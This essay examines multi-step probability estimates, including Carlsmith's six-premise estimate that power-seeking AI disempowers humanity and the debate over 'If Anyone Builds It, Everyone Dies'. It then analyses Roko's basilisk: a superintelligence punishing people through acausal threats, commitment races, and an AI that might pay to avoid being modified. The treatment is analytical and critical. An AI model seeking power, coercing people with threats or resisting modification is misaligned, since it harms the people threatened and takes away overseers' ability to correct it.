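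Jeff Kaufman made this complaint after Yudkowsky called his estimate for cryonics an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he replied that all his figures were conditional, as a footnote in his original post had explained. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had also looked for other routes to revival, but found none that mattered. He expected any revival to work by scanning the brain and running it on a computer, and gave reviving the frozen body less than a 0.1% chance.

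Kaufman conceded that his first version had a different problem, which he later corrected. It had so many "other" categories that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for unlisted reasons. He denied that he had wanted a low answer, since he had chosen a threshold in advance and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it.

Kaufman's defence against the first error is less complete. A reader commented under Yudkowsky's post that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance to everything going well through the long period of storage. If everything did go well, the reader argued, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics becoming popular and well funded, which would also make it more likely that someone would develop the technology for revival. Kaufman had allowed for some links of this kind. He thought the cost of running a simulated person was unlikely to be an obstacle,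 because a society able to scan brains would probably have cheap computers. But he agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully take them in, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less.

### Adding up too many routes

Critics of long chains can make the opposite mistake. They may list many ways an outcome could happen, give each a little too much probability, and add them up. Suppose an outcome has ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a true probability of 0.02, for a total of 0.2. Someone who thinks 0.05 is a modest estimate for each route will get 0.5. Adding more unlikely routes raises the total, just as adding steps to a chain lowers its probability.

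If several of the routes can happen together, adding their probabilities overstates the chance that at least one happens, even when each probability is correct. For ten independent routes at 0.1 each, the sum is 1, but the chance that at least one happens is about 0.65. People who say only that there are "many ways this could happen" can make the same mistake. Tetlock's scenario exercises, where the experts' probabilities added up to more than 1, suggest this is a real risk.

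### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, contains one of the best-known estimates of this kind. He estimated the probability that humanity would lose control of advanced AI systems by 2070, with catastrophic results. He meant systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain by having power over people. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

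| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
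| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith discussed the multiple-stage fallacy in the report. He acknowledged that his six premises left out some routes to the same catastrophe, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This was a weak test, because he was used to thinking about the six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

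He acknowledged that his estimate was unstable. Low and high figures for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to several premises can produce an increase that large. If the probabilities of the first five premises rise to 75%, 85%, 50%, 70% and 50%, the total is 10.6%, twice the original figure, although none of them has risen by more than ten points.

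AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that 65% for the first premise now looks too low. Raising it to 100% without changing the others gives 7.9%, but this may repeat Silver's error, because whatever made progress faster than Carlsmith expected may also affect the later premises. Rapid progress could raise their probabilities by leaving less time to learn how to control these systems, or lower them by making governments and companies take the danger more seriously.

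### Did the number of premises determine the answer?

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he observed that people who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of around 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.5%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate lies between these figures, so Soares worried that it came mostly from the form of the argument.

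Soares's figures for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly estimated the six premises, he got 69%. He took the gap as a sign that he too had failed to raise his later figures enough, and he thought the true probability was higher than either result.

His explanation of Carlsmith's 5% is not convincing by itself. Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure, and reviewers of his report who used the same premises gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to 65%, or higher if Soares is included. A list of six premises evidently doesn't force anyone towards 1.5%, but it may still lower people's estimates somewhat. One reviewer's six figures multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%.

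Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to be true. To predict that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him, a forecaster should multiply several small probabilities. A good breakdown separates only distinct claims and makes any shared cause a separate premise. If Trump's skill as a campaigner explained his success at every stage, a forecaster should have asked how likely it was that he was a skilled campaigner. The calculation with weak and strong candidates does this.

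Soares also thought Carlsmith had made the wrong outcome depend on a chain, because in his view humanity survives only if several things go right. His example had three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take the danger seriously. Someone trying to be moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. If there were a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, the total would be about 46%. Soares's example can therefore understate the chance of survival in the same way that he thought Carlsmith had understated the chance of catastrophe. Working out both chains is still a useful check, because the probabilities of survival and catastrophe must add up to 1.

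Much of their disagreement was about the steps. Soares thought an AI system capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage would probably be capable of killing everyone, so there would be few smaller disasters to learn from. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this argument and was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise because of it. It is easier to make progress on a dispute about one conditional probability than on a dispute about whether 5% or 77% feels right.

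### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The same argument came up again after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book says that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's, everyone will die. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at only 2.6%. He listed five things that could prevent it and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

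| What might prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance of catastrophe remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| An AI system does something alarming and people shut the technology down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI can't defeat humanity even if it tries | 20% | 2.6% |

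Harms accused the blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had anticipated this in the review, where he wrote that his figures were conditional and that people can also go wrong by failing to multiply. He thought his case differed from Silver's because Trump's early victories made later ones very likely, whereas if ordinary training failed to make AI safe, researchers could still have a good chance of finding something better.

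Harms answered that the blogger had labelled the figures conditional but hadn't estimated them that way. The third row assumes that ordinary training has already failed to make AI safe, yet some of the blogger's reasons for optimism there were about the same kind of training, including rewarding an AI system for good behaviour in many different environments. Harms suggested merging the two rows, which would give a 91% chance that one method or the other works. Anyone who hesitates to say 91% has found an inconsistency in the figures. Lowering the merged figure to 70% would raise the chance of catastrophe from 2.6% to 8.6%.

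This is Harms's best point. If ordinary training fails, the problem is probably harder than the blogger expected, so he should also be less confident that more advanced methods would work. He might still have good reasons to expect those methods to succeed, but they would have to be different ones.

Harms also divided the fourth row into parts. The AI system has to do something frightening, people have to notice, they have to unite against it, they have to win, and they then have to ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has a probability of 80%, the chance that all five happen is 33%. Using that in place of the blogger's 60% raises the chance of catastrophe to about 4.4%, or to nearly 15% if the two rows on training and research are also merged at 70%. But this calculation is open to the same objection as Silver's. Governments that could unite and win would probably find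 it easier to agree on a ban, so the later steps should have probabilities above 80%.

The blogger's list also leaves out some routes. People might use an obedient AI system to commit mass murder, a danger he estimated separately at about 8%. Humanity might also lose power gradually, without any system attempting a takeover. Harms preferred to ask two questions, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether things will go well if they do. The book is about the second question. On the blogger's figures, the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds it is 2.9%.

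A long list of steps can push the estimate down. Using only two questions avoids this but makes the estimate harder to examine. Carlsmith had warned that a short argument can hide how many things need to be true. A person who gives 90% to "it will go badly" may be relying on five uncertain claims without having examined any of them.

### Does breaking a question into parts help?

Two disputed examples can't show whether the method usually makes forecasts worse. Kaufman asked for more cases and offered one where it works well. Businesses often estimate how many people will buy something by multiplying the share who click on an advertisement, the share of those who open an account, and the share of those who pay. He finds these estimates much better than guessing the final figure directly. But a business can draw on thousands of earlier customers for each step and soon see whether the total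 was right. Silver and Carlsmith had nothing comparable. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that the project's best forecasters used staged estimates all the time, but this is one person's recollection and the comment gave no scores.

In 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong published experiments on whether people estimate a quantity better if they break it into factors and multiply them. Doing so helped when the quantity was very large and people had little idea of its size, but it often made estimates of more familiar quantities less accurate. This supports using a breakdown when a direct guess would be far off, and being more careful with one otherwise. But the experiments tested estimates of quantities, not the probabilities of one-off events, so the results may not carry over to forecasts of such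 events.

When people multiply quantities, some of their guesses are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. If six guesses are each wrong by a factor of 1.2 in a random direction, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If all six are too low by that factor, the product is too low by a factor of about 3. The errors Yudkowsky describes are all in the same direction, so a long chain magnifies them.

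### How to check a chain

These disputes suggest a way to check a staged forecast. Suppose a city plans to open a tram line by 2035. A forecaster assigns a probability of 0.7 to the council's approval, 0.6 to a government grant, 0.85 to surviving a court challenge, and 0.6 to finishing construction on time. The product is 0.21.

She should also estimate the overall probability without looking at the product, preferably from similar cases. Suppose 35% of comparable tram lines opened by their planned date. Four equal steps would each need a probability of about 0.77 to multiply to 0.35. Two of hers are 0.6, so she should review those first.

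She now goes through the steps in order. At each one, she imagines that the earlier steps have happened and asks what would explain them. She realises that councils rarely approve a line until the government has informally promised to pay for part of it, so if the council approves, the chance of a grant is about 0.8 rather than 0.6. The product rises to 0.29. She should also try merging two steps or splitting one. If her total changes, at least one of her figures is wrong.

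Next she looks for other routes. If the government refuses the grant, the city may have a 0.2 chance of raising the money from private investors. That route has a probability of

0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.014

and brings the total to 0.30. She has counted only cases where the government refuses, so the two routes can't overlap and she can safely add them.

She then has to allow for whatever isn't on her list, which can raise or lower the figure. If one in ten projects that look on course runs into trouble nobody foresaw, her 0.30 falls to 0.27. If, when the listed routes fail, the line still has a 0.03 chance of opening on time in some way she hasn't thought of, the total goes back up to 0.29. She also has to allow for any doubt about the reasoning itself.

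Her two estimates are now 0.29 and 0.35, close enough to settle on about 0.3. If they had stayed far apart, say at 0.05 and 0.35, averaging them would hide the problem. She would need to find out whether this tram line faces obstacles that the comparable ones didn't, or whether she still hasn't accounted for what success at the early steps would mean. If she can't tell, she should report both figures and say which steps cause the gap. Whenever a step succeeds or fails, she should re-estimate the remaining ones. *Did data journalism lose*, another article on the 2016 race, criticises Silver's website for committing itself to the six stages in the summer of 2015; by early February 2016, Trump had become a near-certain nominee.

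## What did Roko's post argue, and what would have to be true?

The assumptions behind Roko's basilisk are hard to identify because Roko wrote for people who already accepted most of them. He posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence that Yudkowsky had founded the year before. In his argument, the punishments come from a benevolent superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The argument was later named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly put a person in danger.

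### Newcomb's problem

Suppose a machine that predicts people's choices almost perfectly offers a woman two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the machine predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The machine has already made its prediction and filled the boxes. The physicist William Newcomb devised this problem in 1960, and philosophers still disagree about whether she should take one box or both.

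She gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the machine predicted. But if the machine is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average as long as the machine is right more than 50.05% of the time.

According to causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best effects. The woman's choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so on this theory she should take both. According to evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, so she should take only one. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), the blogger Siggy describes a case where evidential decision theory seems to go wrong. Suppose people who chew gum die of throat abscesses more often, but only because people prone to abscesses tend to like gum. Chewing it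 protects them. Avoiding gum would be evidence of a healthy throat, but most people think it is better to chew.

Yudkowsky wanted a theory on which people take one box and chew the gum. In his timeless decision theory, a person chooses as if she were deciding the result of her reasoning everywhere it takes place. She should take one box because the machine predicted her choice by modelling that reasoning. The condition of her throat doesn't depend on her reasoning, so she should chew the gum.

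The cryptographer Wei Dai then developed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best policy for all the situations it might face, rather than the best act in its present situation. Timeless, updateless and the later functional decision theory are called logical decision theories. In all three, an agent making a choice takes into account what other agents do because they predict or share its reasoning. None of these theories was complete in 2010. According to the page *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote 120 pages about timeless decision theory but put off presenting the formal algorithm.

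### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

LessWrong's wiki illustrates the same disagreement with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $10, they get $10 | You get $0, they get $15 |
| You defect | You get $15, they get $0 | You get $1, they get $1 |

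Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who follow causal decision theory both defect and get $1 each, although they could have had $10 each by cooperating. They would defect even if they were exact copies of each other. But exact copies make the same choice, so they can only get $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better.

The players may not have to be exact copies. Caspar Oesterheld discusses the view that people should cooperate with anyone similar enough to them, an idea Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality". A player who accepts this view should cooperate in the game above if the other player has more than a 62.5% chance of making the same choice.

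Two agents who follow timeless decision theory can cooperate if each knows that the other follows it. They can do this without exchanging messages or signing a contract, even if they live at different times.

### Alice and Bob

Roko thought that agents might be able to make threats in the same way. LessWrong's wiki explains his reasoning with Alice, who is alive now, and Bob, a computer program that doesn't exist yet. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If Alice knows Bob's code exactly and is certain that he will exist one day, she seems to have a reason to leave him the money. This is an acausal threat, which is meant to work through one agent's prediction of another, with no message or physical influence between them.

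By the time Bob exists, Alice has already left the money or kept it. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he won't waste resources punishing her, because punishment can't change what she did. Alice can see this in his code, so she can safely ignore him. But if Bob follows a logical decision theory, he may reason that Alice has, in effect, a copy of his code in her head. His decision about punishment is then connected to her decision about the money, like the choices of two copies in the prisoner's dilemma.

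This is similar to Newcomb's problem, except that the human now predicts the machine. Bob gains nothing by punishing Alice after she has refused, just as the woman gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 once the machine has filled the boxes. Each is willing to take a loss because being predictably willing could bring a larger reward. Critics dispute whether a theory that supports cooperation must also support threats.

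The idea of bargaining with a future AI predates Roko's post. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces one version to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson about how people might use such a bargain to persuade a hostile AI to spare them. In March 2010, Stuart Armstrong wrote on LessWrong about "acausal blackmail" as a consequence of timeless decision theory.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

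Roko was criticising a plan for a benevolent AI. In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should aim for humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. He thought an AI whose goals left out part of what people value could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing those goals. Since nobody can write down everything people value, the AI would have to work it out.

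Yudkowsky later called the proposal obsolete, but LessWrong users were still discussing it as a plan in 2010. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) gave it as an example of a solution that might be the best one but might also be very difficult to implement.

### The post of 23 July 2010

Roko was then an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On 22 July, he wrote about people who think preventing human extinction is the most important cause and feel guilty about neglecting their families for it. The next day, he published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky soon deleted it, but copies survive.

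In this post, Roko considered what might happen after a "positive singularity", rapid growth in machine intelligence that turns out well for humanity. He supposed it would produce a "singleton", a single AI in control of the world. This AI might have committed itself in advance to punishing potential donors who knew about existential risks but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would make people give more, which would improve the chances of a positive singularity. Roko thought an AI pursuing coherent extrapolated volition might act this way "if it were an acausal decision-maker".

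Roko's version of the threat was narrower than many later ones. People who ignored existential risks would get "a world of fun and plenty". The AI would punish people who were already trying to reduce the risks, perhaps the less generous half of them. Roko added that donors who gave more out of fear would be even more likely targets, presumably because they had shown that threats worked on them. He also thought the AI would especially target people who had considered this argument, because they would be better able to predict its behavior.

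Roko accepted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarians judge acts by their total effect on everyone's welfare. RationalWiki explains the reasoning by pointing out that roughly 150,000 people die every day, many of whom a benevolent superintelligence might save. If it could save all of them, a year's delay would mean about 55 million preventable deaths. An AI that only added up gains and losses might therefore be willing to punish a few hundred donors to arrive sooner.

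### The lottery ticket

Roko suggested that worried donors could keep their side of the bargain cheaply by buying a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to give all the winnings to AI research. This relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If a lottery picks its winner by a quantum event, such as which of several million atoms decays first, anyone who buys a ticket will win in some branch. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

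It is unclear why this would satisfy the AI. Suppose a $1 ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning $5 million. Averaged over all the branches, weighted by probability, it raises 50 cents for AI research, so the donor would do better to give the dollar directly. The ticket makes sense only if $5 million in one branch does more good than the same money spread over many, or if the AI cares more about the donor's commitment than about how much she gives. The threat doesn't depend on the many-worlds interpretation, so people can reject the lottery argument and still worry about the punishment.

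### Roko's own conclusion

Roko thought the danger of punishment was a reason not to build this kind of AI. Many people who retell the argument say the opposite, as Rob Bensinger (2015) points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*. When a commenter called Gerard objected that threats of torture would make people storm the Singularity Institute with pitchforks instead of giving it money, Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that would stop an AI from threatening people trying to reduce existential risks.

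Two articles turn Roko's criticism of an AI design into advice for individuals. One in Outer Places, quoted by Bensinger, says Roko claimed that "we should all be working to appease an omnipotent AI". The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents his question as a choice between helping to create an AI that will make humans obsolete and risking eternal punishment.

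Bensinger thinks the mistake comes from confusing "if P, then Q" with "P, therefore Q". Roko argued that if people build an AI to pursue coherent extrapolated volition, it may punish donors who gave too little. Someone who is sure people will build such an AI might conclude that donors should give more. Roko concluded instead that people shouldn't build it, because the punishment would be terrible.

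Retellings that describe the basilisk as an argument for donating have some basis, because Roko's post discussed how donors might protect themselves, and his lottery ticket was a cheap way to comply. But Bensinger notes that people who describe it this way never cite anyone who used it to argue for donating.

Roko's conclusion also requires less confidence than a prediction would. He wrote only of an "ominous possibility", and even a small chance of disaster can be a good reason to reject a design if a safer one is available.

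### The eight links

The threat to an individual donor depends on a chain of eight assumptions. Roko stated some of them and took others for granted.

| Link | What has to be true | How Roko treated it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People build a superintelligence. | Took it for granted as a real possibility |
| 2 | One such system gains lasting control and has broadly benevolent aims. | Stated it as a supposition |
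| 3 | Its decision theory lets a later threat bear on earlier choices. | Stated it as a supposition |
| 4 | It judges punishment acceptable and worth the cost. | Stated that it might accept the injustice, but took the cost for granted |
| 5 | It can identify or recreate the people concerned. | Took it for granted |
| 6 | People today can model it well enough for the threat to bind. | Stated that thinking about the AI increases the danger, but took people's ability to model it for granted |
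| 7 | These people should care about a recreated copy as about themselves. | Took it for granted |
| 8 | Compliance advances its aims. | Stated it |

Other writers divide the argument differently. Siggy counts four or five premises unfamiliar to most people outside LessWrong, while RationalWiki lists twelve conditions.

### Why a reader in 2010 might have accepted them

Many LessWrong users expected that an AI able to improve its own design would become far more intelligent than people (link 1). If so, the first such system might plausibly outpace its rivals and take control (link 2). These users were much less confident that it would be benevolent. But the Singularity Institute was trying to make sure that it would be, and Roko was asking what would happen if the institute succeeded.

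Link 3 would have seemed plausible to readers who thought that a rational agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. They could expect a superintelligence to reach the same view on its own, or its designers to give it a decision theory like Yudkowsky's. They might also have assumed the theory would work for threats as well as for cooperation.

Readers who accepted that a threat could influence earlier choices also had some reason to think that a benevolent AI would use one (link 4). In 2007, Yudkowsky had argued that torturing one person for 50 years would be better than letting a vast enough number of people each get a dust speck in the eye. In the comments on his post, Roko wrote that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 10⁴¹ lives on average, far outweighing the suffering of a few donors. Yudkowsky denied that a benevolent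 AI would torture people for failing to help create it.

If the donors are still alive when the AI arrives, it only has to find out who they are and how much they gave (link 5). If they have died, it has to recreate them. LessWrong users commonly thought of a mind as a pattern of information that a computer could run, so they could imagine a superintelligence reconstructing a person from whatever records survived. RationalWiki objects that an accurate copy would require an enormous amount of information that no longer exists. The objection is strong because intelligence alone can't recover lost information, but it doesn't apply to donors who are still alive.

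Link 6 could look plausible because Roko's readers were used to reasoning about idealised agents. They might have thought they didn't need to know the AI's code as exactly as Alice knows Bob's, as long as they could predict that the AI would punish people who refused to help. One of the main disputes is whether such a rough prediction is enough.

Yudkowsky believes that an exact copy of a person *is* that person, because nothing makes one of them the original. Readers who agreed with him had reason to fear a copy's punishment as their own (link 7). Siggy rejects this view and is baffled that anyone would be selfish on behalf of a future copy. A person who sees the copy as someone else might still want to prevent its torture, but would have no more reason to than if the AI threatened a stranger.

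In February 2010, Armstrong had suggested a different reason for fear, that people might already be copies in a simulation. If an AI runs 99 accurate simulations of a donor's life, and neither the donor nor her copies can tell which is the original, she might think there is a 99% chance that she is a copy and that the AI could punish her directly. Roko didn't use this argument, but it would make link 7 unnecessary. Link 7 would also be unnecessary if the AI arrived while the donor was still alive.

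Finally, complying with the threat has to help the AI achieve its aims (link 8). The Singularity Institute had once claimed that every dollar donated to it saved eight lives, so people who believed this could easily think that an AI would want them to give more. Roko anticipated the objection that nobody would take the threat seriously enough to act on it, and replied that one person at the institute was already severely worried. But that person's worry doesn't show that the threat would make anyone give more money.

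The science fiction writer Charles Stross has argued that if an AI reaches superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself, people living now will have only a very indirect role in creating it. He compares punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children. His argument makes it harder to say how much any one donor's money would help, but it doesn't rule out link 8, because an indirect contribution can still matter.

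Some of the earlier links can also make link 8 less likely. RationalWiki points out that an AI able to recreate dead donors could also recreate everyone who died before it could save them. If a copy really is the same person, those people aren't lost, and the AI has much less reason to want to arrive sooner. This objection works against the argument from 150,000 deaths a day, but less well against Roko's own version, in which the donations make a positive singularity more likely, because if humanity never builds a benevolent AI, there may be nobody to bring the dead back.

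Roko's reaction to his own argument is another reason to doubt link 8. He thought the threat was a reason to oppose this kind of AI, and he sided with the people who would storm the institute. If enough people reacted the same way, making the threat would lower the AI's chances of existing.

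## Would a future agent have a reason to carry out the threat?

The most common objection to Roko's argument is that the AI would have no reason to punish anyone, because punishment uses resources and, as with Bob and Alice, can't change what people have already done. Punishing theft may deter the next thief, but an AI that already exists doesn't need anyone else to help create it. Yudkowsky made this objection in a 2014 comment. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a page of answers for anxious LessWrong readers, reprints the comment.

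Roko suggested that the AI might have committed itself in advance to punishing people. Commitments often make threats credible, as when a government passes a law forbidding itself to pay ransoms. But the AI can't commit itself to anything until it exists, and by then people have already decided whether to make the donations it wanted.

The objection applies only to an AI that punishes people as a means to something else. An AI that valued revenge for its own sake would punish them whatever its decision theory. Roko's AI is benevolent, so it would count the suffering as another reason not to punish anyone. If it follows causal decision theory, it would have no reason to carry out the threat.

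### Acting on what one has already seen

This objection doesn't hold as it stands under logical decision theories. Yudkowsky pointed out that most arguments against the view that rational players always defect in a prisoner's dilemma also count against the view that punishing past behaviour is pointless.

The closest standard example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A woman can take one or both of two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and a predictor puts $1 million in the second only if the predictor expects the woman to take that box alone when she sees it full. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, show that someone who follows causal or evidential decision theory will take both boxes, because she can see that the million is already there. A predictor who is right 99% of the time will usually foresee this and leave the second box empty. Under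 functional decision theory, the woman should leave the $1,000 behind even though she can see what is in both boxes. People who would leave it end up far richer on average, as in the original problem.

Roko's AI is in a similar position, because it can see who gave and who didn't. If it follows causal or evidential decision theory, it has no reason to punish anyone. If it follows functional decision theory, it chooses based on what people would have done if its decision procedure had produced a different answer. People who could predict that it would punish them might have given more, so it may punish someone even when it knows they refused.

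Whether this is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Suppose a donation is worth G to the AI and punishing someone costs it C. Let p be the probability that a person gives if the AI would really punish her for refusing, and q the probability that she gives if it wouldn't. An AI that would punish her gets pG − (1 − p)C on average, and one that wouldn't gets qG. Punishing is better only if

(p − q) × G > (1 − p) × C

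Suppose G is 100 and C is 1. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, the AI gets 49.5 by being willing to punish and 10 otherwise. But if p is also 0.1, being willing to punish gets it only 9.1, which is less than 10. The threat is worth carrying out only if the AI's actual decision affects what the person does. Yudkowsky gave two reasons to think it doesn't: people can refuse to give in to threats, and they can't tell whether the AI is bluffing.

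### Refusing blackmail

In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote that people should accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. Nobody gains by threatening a person who would not give in even to a threat she believed. He called this obvious, but acknowledged that nobody had yet proved it formally.

In an example Yudkowsky and Soares later gave, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

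A victim who follows causal or evidential decision theory will pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer can predict this, so she starts the program. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse even after receiving the blackmail letter, so a blackmailer who always predicts correctly will never send one to a victim who follows it.

If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, the right policy depends on how often she wrongly expects a victim to pay.

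| Chance that she wrongly expects payment | Average loss for a victim who would pay | Average loss for a victim who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 |

Refusing is better at any error rate below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares say the victim should pay at a rate of 0.011%, but this is probably a slip for 0.11%, since a refuser would lose only $110 on average at 0.011%.

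The result depends on the blackmailer responding to her prediction. If she started the program against everyone, refusing would no longer prevent the blackmail, and even a victim who follows functional decision theory should pay. Blackmailing everyone would be a bad plan for her, because she gains $1,000 from each victim who pays and loses $1 million on each who refuses. She would profit only if payers outnumbered refusers by more than 1,000 to 1.

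Roko's AI might find an indiscriminate threat more attractive, because punishing someone could use far fewer resources than a donation provides. Suppose a donation is worth 100 units (G), punishing one person uses 1 unit (C), and nobody would give without the threat. Punishing every refuser would then be worthwhile if just over 1% of people gave in, so one person's refusal might not protect her. But an AI able to study people closely could work out who would have refused even under threat, and it would save resources by leaving them alone. Refusal therefore protects people best when nearly everyone refuses or when the AI can identify those who would refuse.

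People who refuse all threats also need a way to tell threats from offers. "I will reward you if you help" and "I will treat you worse if you don't" can describe the same pair of outcomes. A LessWrong commenter suggests that blackmail involves treating someone worse than one normally would. This definition is hard to apply when people disagree about what normal treatment is, but torture by a benevolent AI is a clear case, because the AI would have no reason to hurt the person without the threat.

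### Who commits first?

A blackmailer who knows that her victim would otherwise refuse has a reason to commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses. If the victim learns of this before committing to refuse, she does better to pay. But if the victim has already committed to refusing, the blackmailer does better to leave her alone. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If both commit before learning what the other has done, the blackmailer carries out the threat and both lose.

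Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, calls this a commitment race. He worries that agents rushing to commit will do so before they have thought carefully, with disastrous results. His idea weakens Yudkowsky's claim that refusal is the obvious outcome, because a theory that lets victims commit to refusing may also let blackmailers commit to ignoring refusals.

It is unclear who would commit first in Roko's case. The donors live earlier, but logical decision theories don't give the earlier agent an automatic advantage. If a person has never thought about the AI, it can't influence her by committing to ignore her refusal. Commitment races are a more serious worry for two AI systems that can examine each other in detail.

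### Retro-blackmail

An AI that began with causal decision theory might later replace it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains why the change wouldn't necessarily make the AI carry out threats about the past.

In the first thought experiment, an AI has grown rich by trading shares. A researcher who has its code, and can predict it perfectly, builds a virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million. If he releases it, the AI will have a day to stop it by paying him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. An AI that follows causal decision theory would pay once the virus was out, so he releases it.

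This AI would do better by choosing the best policy in advance and following it. The best policy is to refuse, because then the researcher won't release the virus. An AI that follows causal decision theory can work this out too, and if it can modify itself before the researcher gets its code, it will make itself an agent that refuses.

In the "retro-blackmail" case, the researcher already has the AI's original code when the AI gets the chance to change itself. He knows that the AI will have this chance, and he hasn't yet decided whether to release the virus. If the AI would use the chance to become an agent that refuses blackmail, he could work that out from the original code and leave the AI alone.

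But an AI following causal decision theory thinks that its choice now can't affect what the researcher learns from its original code. If it expects him to release the virus anyway, becoming an agent that refuses would cost it $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid being changed.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that might make threats. If it starts with causal decision theory, it may change itself so that people can rely on its future promises and fear its future threats. It would have no reason to extend this change to guesses that people made about it before it existed, because under causal decision theory those guesses are fixed. Roko's argument therefore depends on the AI having a logical decision theory from the start, or acquiring one for some other reason.

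### The incentive to bluff

Even an AI that could influence people in the past would prefer to do so without punishing anyone. The table shows the AI's payoff from one person if a donation adds 100 and a punishment subtracts 1.

| | The person gives | The person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The AI would punish a refusal | 100 | −1 |
| The AI is bluffing | 100 | 0 |

Bluffing works as well for the AI as a real threat if the person donates, and better if she refuses. The AI has a reason to make the threat real only if she can tell the difference and would donate only if the threat were real.

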